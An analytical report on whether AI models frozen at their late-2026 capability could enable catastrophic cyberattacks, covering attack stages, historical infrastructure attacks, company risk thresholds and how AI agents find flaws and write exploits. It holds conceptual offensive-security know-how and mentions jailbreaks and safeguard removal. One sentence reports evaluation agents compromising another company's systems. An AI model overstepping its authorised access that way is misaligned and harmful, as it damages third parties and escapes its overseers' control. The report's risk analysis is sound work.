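# Could Today's AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks Even If It Stopped Improving?

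## What does the question mean, and what would count as a catastrophe?

A cyberattack is the deliberate use of computers to break into, disrupt or damage other computers and whatever they run. Some computers run *critical infrastructure*, the systems whose failure endangers life or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and telecommunications. Attacking these systems used to take people with rare skills. AI models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code, can now do a good part of that work. They often do it as *agents*, taking actions through software tools over many steps instead of answering one question at a time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its new model Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them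 without a person guiding each step.

Much of the worry about AI catastrophe concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist. Some people conclude that a *capability plateau*, a lasting halt in the improvement of the best models, would remove the risk. AI companies' own documents once gave this view some support. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for deciding whether a model is safe to develop and release. When OpenAI published the current version in April 2025, it judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. If that judgement was right, a halt that spring would have left little to fear from AI-assisted hacking, at least on the scale OpenAI had in mind.

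The reply is that a halt in December 2026 would be too late, because the models available then would already be capable enough for catastrophic cyberattacks. Whether this is right depends on what an attack involves and which parts a model can take over.

### How an attack proceeds

Staff at a regional electricity company send email, issue bills and keep customer records on office computers, the company's *information technology* (IT). Its substations and control room depend on *operational technology* (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. They open and close circuit breakers and cut off a line before it overheats. An attacker who wants to black out the region will usually start with the office computers, because that is where the company connects to the internet.

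The intruder first needs a way in. An employee might type a password into a fake login page, or the company might own a remote-access device with a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The code or procedure for using it is an *exploit*. Once the software's maker learns of a flaw, it normally writes a *patch*, a correction that each customer has to install. A vulnerability for which the maker has not yet issued a patch is a *zero-day*, and even a careful customer has little direct protection against it. After disclosure it becomes a *known flaw* (specialists write "N-day"), which attackers can still use on any machine without the patch. Patches even help attackers a little, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Much ordinary intrusion is therefore a race between people who write exploits for published flaws and people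 who install updates.

One employee's account gives limited access, so the intruder tries to gain administrator privileges on the machine, for instance through a second flaw or an administrator's carelessly stored password. The intruder then moves between machines, collecting more passwords, learning how the network fits together and trying not to set off alarms. All this happens in IT. To reach the breakers, the intruder must find a path into OT. A well-run company has only a few guarded connections between the two, but many companies have more.

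The last step is to cause an effect. This is fairly simple in IT, where ransomware operators, for example, encrypt a company's files and demand money for the key. In OT the intruder has to make particular machines do something harmful, which requires knowing the plant, including which controller runs which breaker, which protective device will step in, and how soon engineers can switch to working by hand. Patches reach OT slowly, since a controller may run for decades and updating it can mean stopping the process it controls. But a relief valve or a crew with hand tools has no software to exploit. An attack that never leaves IT can also stop a physical service if the owner shuts the equipment down as a precaution, as the owner of the Colonial fuel pipeline did in 2021.

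Professional testers go through the same steps with the owner's permission, which makes the skill hard to police. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies gaining access, escalating privileges, moving laterally and developing an exploit as "high-risk dual use". It expects to block these actions in Fable 5, its model for general use, until it can better limit them to known good actors.

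### The reply in four premises

Set out in full, the reply to the plateau argument needs four premises.

1. **Uplift.** Present models enable some attackers to do things that the same attackers could not do without AI, or could do only far more slowly or at far greater cost.
2. **Access.** Actors willing to cause mass harm can obtain models that give this uplift.
3. **Reach.** The uplift extends to the steps of an attack that limit its damage.
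4. **Defence.** What defenders gain, much of it from the same models, does not cancel what attackers gain.

If all four hold, catastrophic cyberattacks would be materially more likely with AI stalled at its December 2026 level than in a world without such models. This is what it means for present models to "suffice". The mere possibility of a catastrophic attack proves little, since a capable state might manage one without AI.

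Uplift is a comparison, so it needs a baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the counterpart of OpenAI's rulebook, measures a model's effect against a world without generative AI. OpenAI asks whether an outcome was out of reach with the tools of 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The phrase "by that threat actor" matters most for attacks on infrastructure, because a model that adds nothing to a military hacking unit's abilities may still make a mediocre criminal group competent.

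Not everyone has the same access to the strongest models. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, whose safeguards block high-risk cyber tasks, and as Mythos 5, which lifts those safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and all but one of the cases involved its weaker models. This is some evidence that the restrictions work, though it covers only the misuse that Anthropic caught. An attacker may also talk a model out of its refusals (a *jailbreak*), steal its parameters, or use an *open-weight* model, whose parameters are public so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. The dangerous actor can also be the model itself. OpenAI plans for unauthorised actions by Astra as well as for malicious users, after agents in one of its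 cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

People enthusiastic about AI exploit-writing often overlook reach, meaning how much of an operation the model can help with. Suppose an operation against a power company takes twenty weeks, four of them spent finding flaws and writing exploits. A model that did this part instantly would still leave sixteen weeks of work. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* at one fifth, the gain never exceeds a factor of 1.25, however large *s* is. The formula assumes an attacker who could have done every step anyway. For a group that could never have written the exploit, the model removes an absolute barrier. But the group must still complete the later steps, including the plant-specific work at the end, and if the model doesn't help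 with those, they become the new barrier.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, watch their networks and write patches. In its framework, Google recommends only a moderate level of protection against theft for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, because it thinks automated defence and social adaptation would probably make more expensive security unwarranted. This is a prediction, and the framework includes no measurements to support it.

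The argument's premises must also all be true of the same attacker and the same kind of target. Some attacker must have the model, the skills the model doesn't supply, and the wish to carry out the attack. It would not be enough to show that novices gain the most uplift, that criminals can get second-rate models, and that states know how to damage a turbine, because each of these findings is about a different kind of attacker.

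### What a plateau would hold fixed

The question holds fixed only the ability of the best AI models as of December 2026. These include models that a company reserves for selected partners, so the public may be using weaker ones.

Almost everything else can still change. The price of running a model can fall, and the world can build more computing capacity, so an attacker who can afford one attempt this year could afford a hundred later. Developers can also improve the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and memory and divides up its work. With a better scaffold, a frozen model may well complete an attack that it fails today. AI companies already consider this in their assessments. Google tries to test its models with suitable scaffolding and extra computation, and OpenAI defines its highest cyber threshold in terms of a "tool-augmented" model.

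AI abilities could also spread during a plateau. A developer that catches up with the December 2026 frontier does not break the plateau, since the best models are no better than before, but it could give many more people access to the same abilities, especially if it publishes its model's parameters. Google warns in its framework that releasing a model's parameters may enable people to remove the developer's safeguards. Defence would also keep changing during a plateau, and defenders would have a fixed set of attacking tools to prepare against, which they have lacked so far. Whether these changes would favour attackers or defenders overall is an empirical question that a snapshot of December 2026 cannot settle.

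### Three levels of harm

People who disagree about the risk of a "catastrophe" sometimes mean events of very different sizes, so it helps to define three sizes.

The lowest is a *severe event*, which takes its figures from California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025). The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident, and the act covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without "meaningful human oversight". The legal definition may therefore exclude attacks that people direct using a model as a tool. Such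 attacks matter at least as much for this question, so the definition of a severe event omits the oversight condition.

The dollar threshold for this level is low by the standards of cybercrime. The NotPetya malware passed it in 2017 without any AI. The level also counts only single incidents, so it leaves out damage that builds up over many smaller attacks. A thousand ransomware attacks costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none of them would count as a severe event.

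The highest level is a *global catastrophe*. In the introduction to their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković left the term's boundary vague but gave ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of loss as an example that would clearly qualify. Those figures are 200,000 times the deaths and 10,000 times the dollar loss in SB 53's definition. Most of what people fear from attacks on infrastructure falls between the two, so the middle level is a *national catastrophe*. Our working definition, which is not taken from any law or book, is one incident or campaign that kills thousands of people or disables essential services across a country for weeks.

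The AI companies' terms fall at different points on this scale. OpenAI's "severe harm" is close to a national catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic notes that it is not using any statutory definition.

| Term | People | Damage |
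|---|---|---|
| Severe event (figures from SB 53) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| National catastrophe | Thousands dead | Essential services out across a country for weeks |
| "Severe harm" (OpenAI) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Global catastrophe | On the order of ten million dead | On the order of $10 trillion |
| "Catastrophic risk" (Anthropic) | No figure | Existential threats, destabilised global systems |
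| "Severe harm" (Google) | No figure | No figure |

In each row, either kind of harm is enough.

### Where the companies draw the line on cyber

OpenAI has the most detailed thresholds. A model is *High* in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The worry at this level is more of the attacks that already happen. A model is *Critical* if it can find zero-days of all severity levels and build working exploits for them in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It is also *Critical* if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The risk OpenAI names at this level is catastrophe from "unilateral actors" who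 hack military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI's models went from High to Critical within a year. In February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. It had by then promised to revise the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it judged Astra by the existing wording. It released Astra broadly two days after confirming the rating, as described in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI maintains that Astra has the dangerous ability and that the safeguards around it sufficiently minimise the risk.

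This is awkward for the plateau argument, because OpenAI has placed a current model at a level that it associates with catastrophe. But the rating bears mainly on Uplift. OpenAI's experts reached it through work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Neither condition for a Critical rating requires a model to damage a physical process or keep a service down for any length of time, so a model could be Critical even if Reach were false.

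Google has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google has a lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not for cyber. OpenAI's conditions describe technical feats that a laboratory can test for, whereas applying Google's threshold requires estimating who would attack, what would stop them and how much damage would follow. Google's threshold is closer to this report's question, but much harder to assess with a benchmark.

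The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. This may be because Anthropic's bar is so high, since a cyberattack could be ruinous for a country without threatening human existence, but the policy does not give this as a reason. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and other regulation and which sorts model capabilities into tiers. OpenAI makes a similar division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

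*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) was the first technical report on a single risk domain from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on Anthropic's latest risk assessment, points out that offensive cyber has no chapter or formal rating in the assessment, yet drives more of the changes in it than anything else, from how models are monitored to how their parameters are secured.

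## What damage have cyberattacks on infrastructure done so far, and what limited it?

No cyberattack has yet clearly been a national catastrophe. The costliest, the 2017 outbreak of the Russian malware NotPetya, did about $10 billion of damage, ten times the threshold for a severe event, but most of its victims were working again within weeks. Nearly all of this history predates useful help from AI, so it can serve as a baseline for measuring how much AI helps attackers. We can also see from it which obstacles held attackers back, and therefore what a model would have to help them overcome.

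### Attacks on industrial equipment

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was the first malware known to have destroyed industrial machinery. It reached the control computers at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, although they had no internet connection, and changed the speed of the centrifuges until many broke. Meanwhile, the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. The security company Symantec traced its development to 2005, and journalists have described tests on real centrifuges of the same type. Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of the plant's total, and replaced them. Stuxnet also spread to about 100,000 computers, but it did no physical damage outside Natanz because its developers had designed it to act only on one arrangement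 of equipment.

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control software of Ukrainian power companies and opened circuit breakers at about thirty substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers, disabled the devices that carried remote commands and flooded a call centre with fake calls. The hackers belonged to Sandworm, which US prosecutors later identified as a unit of Russian military intelligence, and had been in the companies' networks for at least six months. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within one to six hours.

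A year later Sandworm attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv with malware that could send commands to grid equipment automatically. Part of the city lost power for about an hour. Joe Slowik of Dragos, an industrial security company, argued in 2019 that the hackers had intended much greater harm. In his reconstruction, they also tried to disable the relays that protect lines from overheating, so that crews hurrying to restore power would damage the equipment themselves, but a mistake in the hackers' code made the attempt fail.

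The attack with the most obvious potential to kill people took place in 2017 at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Such plants have safety controllers, separate from the ones that run the process, which shut the process down if a pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. An attacker who quietly disabled them and then pushed the process out of that range could cause an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The malware used in Saudi Arabia, Triton, gave its operators access to these controllers, but their tampering caused faults that twice shut the plant down safely before investigators found the malware. The US government later blamed a Russian state research institute. Press accounts date the first intrusion to 2014, so the attackers may have had three years to prepare and still made a mistake that triggered the shutdowns.

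### Poland, December 2025

The best-documented recent case is a set of attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. They targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant supplying heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of the country's national teams for responding to computer incidents, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* because their only purpose was destruction.

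The attacker got into the wind and solar farms through remote-access devices that required only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so a single stolen account may have given access to several farms. Much of the control equipment still had its factory password. The attacker corrupted the equipment's built-in software or deleted its files, and the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that the attacker had enough access to threaten generation too, and that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

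Signs of intrusion at the large heat plant went back to March 2025, though investigators could not confirm that the same people were behind the activity in spring and in December. The intruder stole passwords, showed a particular interest in the industrial control systems, and then ran a *wiper*, a program that destroys data, on more than 100 machines. The plant's security software detected changes to decoy files it had planted and stopped the wiper. A modified version also failed the same day.

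CERT Polska took more than three months to work out what had happened at a smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. According to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attacker reached the plant through one of the wind farms. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile network that the grid company uses to communicate with remote sites, and a configuration error let any device on the network contact any other. The attacker began scanning the network on 18 December, found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password, and spent about a week exploring the systems behind it. On the morning of the 29th, they stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a new password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down.

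The plant's operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attacker was still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way that day, so staff first suspected that a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it already knew of the other attacks, which suggests that the public record of industrial sabotage may be missing some cases.

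It remains unclear who carried out the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska pointed to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to a different group, Sandworm. AI contributed little, if anything. A language model probably wrote one function in the wiper that hit the manufacturer, which slowed the program down.

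### Water and power in 2026

The United States began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iranian hackers have since targeted American infrastructure. In April, the US environmental regulator, the FBI and two other agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting control equipment at water utilities and had disrupted some of it (EPA, 2026). A much larger wave in late July affected more than 100 organisations in at least 12 states, according to *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks* (Greig, 2026).

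The attacks on water systems had mostly small effects. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. In early August, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported no widespread disruption to water supply or treatment. In the worst case, attackers locked operators out and shut down a pumping station in Georgia. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran’s Water Signal* identifies the utility as Clayton County's, which serves 300,000 people near Atlanta. Water pressure fell, but the utility restored service within hours.

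Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a count of the publicly known attacks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank: 55 in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. CSIS rated the severity of the Georgia attack "medium" and every other one lower. In a separate CSIS commentary, *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah wrote that the attackers used basic methods, looking for control equipment that its owners had connected to the internet with default passwords or none. Shah credited the affected states with preventing flooding or contamination by quickly switching to manual controls and backup water.

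Iranian hackers also reportedly shut down a small British power plant for four days in August. No customer lost power, according to *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026). Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, who has experience in power plants, told Greig that an adversary who understood the systems at such a plant could do real damage. We can't tell from the four-day shutdown alone whether these attackers understood them.

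### Attacks on ordinary computers

The most expensive attacks did not need to reach industrial equipment. To launch NotPetya, Sandworm broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and by April 2017 was hiding malicious code in the program's updates. On 27 June it used the updates to release NotPetya, which scrambled every computer it reached and then spread by itself, using passwords from each machine's memory and a known Windows flaw that many organisations had not patched. Any multinational with an office in Ukraine could be hit. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million and rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, including the state oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

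In 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, the company whose pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They logged in with a stolen password on 29 April and demanded a ransom on 7 May. Colonial shut the pipeline down as a precaution and restarted it five days later. It paid $4.4 million, much of which the FBI recovered. Drivers emptied petrol stations in several states, but the shortage ended soon after the restart because the pipeline was undamaged.

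Criminals did far more damage in 2024 by attacking Change Healthcare, a company that handles insurance claims and payments for much of the US health system. They entered on 12 February through a remote-access portal that had no second login check, and nine days later they encrypted the company's systems. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country had trouble filing claims for weeks. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74 percent of hospitals reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. The owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and put the attack's total cost for the year at about $3 billion. Hospitals kept treating patients, partly because UnitedHealth lent healthcare providers almost $9 billion while claims were stuck.

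An accident later that year gives some idea of how far failure can spread when many organisations depend on the same software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies alone lost $5.4 billion. Yet the update affected fewer than 1 percent of Windows machines and destroyed no data.

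In November 2026, a series of American outages stopped flights for hours and disrupted banks. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence that the outages were connected or malicious, so they do not count as an attack here.

### Where these events fall on the scale of harm

| Event | Preparation | How long the main effect lasted | Known cost | Level |
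|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Several years | Months | About 1,000 centrifuges | Below severe |
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months | One to six hours | No public figure | Below severe |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Months | About an hour | No public figure | Below severe |
| Triton, 2017 | Up to three years | Two plant shutdowns | No public figure | Below severe |
| NotPetya, 2017 | At least two months | Days to weeks | About $10 billion | Severe |
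| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Eight days | Five days | $4.4 million ransom, plus an unknown wider cost | Probably below severe |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Nine days | Weeks to months | About $3 billion | Severe |
| CrowdStrike (accident), 2024 | None | Days | At least $5.4 billion | Severe in size |
| Poland, 2025 | 11 days at the small heat plant, perhaps nine months at the large one | Short outage at one plant | No public figure | Below severe |
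| US water systems, 2026 | Unclear | Hours in the worst case | No public figure | Below severe |

Both attacks in the severe category qualify because of their financial losses, and both hit ordinary office and server computers. Most attacks that reached industrial equipment took longer to prepare, and they caused far less financial damage. The Change Healthcare attack came closest to a national catastrophe. It disrupted insurance claims processing across the country for several weeks, which would nearly meet our definition if claims processing were an essential service. However, the essential service is medical care, which continued.

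The table contains little information about deaths, which are hard to attribute to a cyberattack. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared US hospitals before and after ransomware attacks. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, from 2016 to 2021. The total may therefore have passed 50, but the deaths were spread over many separate incidents.

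### What kept the damage down

Knowledge of individual plants was scarce. Stuxnet's developers needed to know which machines Natanz used and how they would respond, and this knowledge was useless anywhere else. In Poland, the attacker tried to reach several motor drives at the small heat plant and failed, probably because the reconnaissance was incomplete. A shortage of such knowledge mainly makes it harder to turn access into lasting physical damage, but it doesn't prevent crude sabotage, as the attacks on the wind farms showed.

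Even a well-informed attacker may run into protection that works independently of the main controls. In the Triton attack in Saudi Arabia, the safety controllers shut the plant down when the attackers mishandled them. Hackers can't tamper with a mechanical relief valve, but Triton showed that owners cannot assume the same of electronic safety systems.

Workers ended the Ukrainian blackout and kept American water flowing by operating equipment by hand. Manual operation requires enough trained staff, and it works better for thirty substations than for three thousand because each crew can only be in one place at a time. Colonial's pipeline and Change's claims network had no manual substitute of comparable capacity.

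Fast recovery also did much to limit the damage. The Polish plant had usable backups, and Maersk could buy new computers. But if an attack destroyed large transformers or turbines, manufacturers might need months or years to replace them. Slowik's reading of the 2016 attack is worrying because it suggests Sandworm knew that a blackout is brief unless the equipment breaks.

The damage also depends on how centralized the infrastructure is. The United States has over 150,000 separate water systems, according to Small Wars Journal, and many are locally managed and have little money for security. Individual utilities are therefore easy to attack, but an attacker would have to succeed against a great many of them to have a national effect. By contrast, single failures at Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike each had national effects.

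### The subversive trilemma

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer has a theory of why hacking so often disappoints the states that use it. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer argues that a cyber operation resembles the work of spies and saboteurs more than an armed attack, because the attacker has to turn someone else's systems against their owner without the owner noticing in time. Three things then trade off against each other:

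- **Speed**, the time an operation takes to produce its effect.
- **Intensity**, the amount of harm it does.
- **Control**, the attacker's ability to decide what happens, and to whom.

Improving a cyberattack's speed, impact or control usually worsens at least one of the other two. A hurried attacker learns less about the target, so the effect tends to be weak or unpredictable. Larger effects require deeper access, which takes time and gives defenders more chances to notice. Malware that spreads by itself does more harm with less effort, but its makers cannot control it.

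Maschmeyer developed the argument from Russian operations against Ukraine, including both blackouts and NotPetya, so cases from elsewhere are a fairer test. The attack on the small Polish heat plant fits the argument well. The attacker took 11 days to get from the first scan of the mobile network to the sabotage, and hit the intended plant, but the effect was so weak that no customer noticed.

The Change Healthcare attack is much harder to fit into Maschmeyer's trilemma. The criminals needed nine days, confined the attack to one company and caused losses of about $3 billion. Maschmeyer could reply that their control was poor, since they fell out over the ransom and a second gang then demanded more money for the stolen data, but this happened in the aftermath. The trilemma seems to describe attacks on ordinary targets. When thousands of organisations depend on one company, their dependence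 can give a quick and fairly simple intrusion a large effect.

If AI shortened reconnaissance and coding, attackers could get more intensity and control in the same time. This would weaken the trilemma but not eliminate it, since the owner could still notice the intruder and disconnect the system.

### Inability or restraint?

Thomas Rid, a scholar of conflict and intelligence, made the classic sceptical case in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). Following the military theorist Clausewitz, Rid counted something as an act of war only if it was potentially violent, a means to an end and political in purpose. Rid argued that no known cyberattack met all three conditions, and that politically motivated attacks were sabotage, espionage or subversion. Rid also thought hacking could make conflict less violent by letting states use code where they would otherwise use bombs.

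The argument has held up well as a claim about war. It is less useful for assessing the risk of catastrophe, because its definition of war excludes some relevant events, such as an extortion gang accidentally paralysing a country's hospitals.

Damage may also have been limited because the states able to cause serious harm have chosen not to. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye listed several reasons for such restraint besides good defences: the victim might retaliate, including by military means, the attacker's own economy might suffer, and breaking international norms can damage a state's reputation. On this view, a decade without a disaster is weak evidence of what the most capable states could do.

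The best evidence for restraint is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and kept access to some for at least five years. Much of this access had little value for spying. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt industrial equipment in a crisis or conflict. It mostly used legitimate accounts and tools already on the victims' computers, which makes such intruders hard to find.

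Access held in reserve does no damage by itself, though. China would still have to get from office networks to equipment at many sites and cause lasting effects before defenders removed its access. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much of this Volt Typhoon could manage. Defenders also can't count on an espionage group to limit itself to spying. If CERT Polska has identified the right group, the attack in Poland was the first publicly described destructive activity by that group, which had a long-standing interest in the energy sector, as Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* noted.

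Wars help separate the two explanations, because a state that is already bombing a country has little reason to spare its computers. Russia's most damaging cyberattack on a civilian service in Ukraine since the 2022 invasion probably came in December 2023, when hackers wiped much of the network of Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. Ukrainian officials said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. About 24 million subscribers nationwide lost service, many for days, but the company recovered in little more than a week.

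Missiles have done far more damage to Ukraine's power supply than cyberattacks have. In December 2026, when Russian strikes had caused long blackouts in Kyiv, pro-Russian hackers defaced the website that residents used to follow the outages, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*. Deterrence can hardly explain this difference. But the war doesn't show that a cyberattack on a less prepared country would fail. Ukraine has had years of practice repairing its grid, and Russia may see little point in spending months hacking a substation that it can hit with a drone.

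Small Wars Journal offers two explanations for Iran's attacks on American water systems. Iran may have been sending a warning while holding back its full strength, or it may have been near the limit of its abilities. The second is more convincing. CSIS lists an Iranian attempt in 2020 to poison Israeli water by raising its chlorine level, which makes it unlikely that concern for civilians held Iran back. Shah also contrasts quick attacks on badly defended targets with tailored capabilities that can take years to develop. Help from AI would matter most to an attacker in Iran's position, with a motive to do serious harm but too little time or skill to do it. China's restraint depends on what it expects to gain or lose, and a better hacking tool would not necessarily change that.

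## How well do present AI models find software flaws and write exploits?

An attacker who wants to do serious harm but lacks the skill or time first needs a way into the target. The best AI models of 2026 can find serious flaws in some of the world's most carefully tested software, and often write exploits for them. This ability is new. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested an agent built on GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them when the researchers gave it the published description of each flaw, but only one when it had to find the flaw itself.

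Most of the detailed evidence about current models comes from Anthropic, which benefits commercially if its models look powerful. Academic benchmarks and outside reviewers provide a partial check on its account.

### How an agent looks for a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection, then give an agent a short prompt that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. They run many agents at once, each starting from a different file. The model first ranks the files from 1 to 5 so that the agents begin with the most promising ones. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5.

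Each agent then works much as a human researcher would. It reads the code and looks for an assumption that may not always hold, such as that a message will never exceed a certain length. It then runs the program on input that breaks the assumption. If nothing happens, the agent revises its guess or adds code that shows what the program is doing internally. If the program crashes, the agent tries to work out why, and whether an outsider could cause the crash on purpose and gain anything from it. Finally, it either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw and how to reproduce it. Another agent reads the report and filters out flaws that are real but unimportant.

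AI is good at finding and exploiting flaws partly because a computer can check the crucial steps. Many serious flaws are *memory errors*, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not be using. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors as they happen, so false reports are easy to catch. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all of them were genuine.

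Automatic checking also makes it worthwhile to try many times. If each run has a chance *p* of finding a certain flaw, and the runs are independent, then *n* runs have a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of finding it at least once. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand runs have about a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw, and at $20 a run they cost $20,000. Without an automatic check, someone would have to read a thousand reports, most of them worthless, to find the flaw.

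Some flaws don't cause a crash. In a *logic flaw*, the program runs as written, but the code breaks the security rules it should enforce, as when a login page lets someone in without a password. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's model also found many of these, but say they could not validate them nearly as reliably as memory errors.

### Why a working exploit is harder

After finding a crash, an attacker who wants to take control of the program still has to make it fail in a precise way, and modern systems have several defences against this. One places code and data at random locations in memory, so that the attacker doesn't know what to overwrite. Another is a *sandbox*, which confines part of a program, such as a browser tab, so that taking it over gives little access to anything else. An attacker may therefore need one flaw to learn where things are in memory, a second to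 change them, and a third to get out of the sandbox. If an exploit has four steps that each work 80 percent of the time, the whole exploit works only 41 percent of the time. A failed attempt may also crash the target and alert its owner.

Models can be good at finding flaws without being good at exploiting them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model without special training for cyber tasks, had improved at identifying flaws but was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but a month later this was no longer true of the company's best model. The gap had favored defenders, who need to find and fix flaws but seldom need a reliable exploit.

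### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners who would use it to secure important software. Anthropic said that in a few weeks of testing the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Independent reviewers had confirmed far fewer flaws. Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. When Carlini and colleagues published their account, the contractors had reviewed 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent. If the remaining findings were equally good, the model would have found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic sends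 its most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws by then, so Anthropic could not publish the details of most of them. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some of the unpublished reports so that it can later prove it had them.

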